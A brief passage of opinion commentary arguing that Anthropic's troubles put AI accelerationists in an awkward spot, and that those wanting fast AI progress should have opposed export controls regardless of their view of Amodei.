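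Anthropic's troubles are awkward for accelerationists because they consider the company a product of doomer thinking, but it also builds some of the most capable AI in the world. Anyone who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible should have opposed the export controls, whatever they thought of Amodei.
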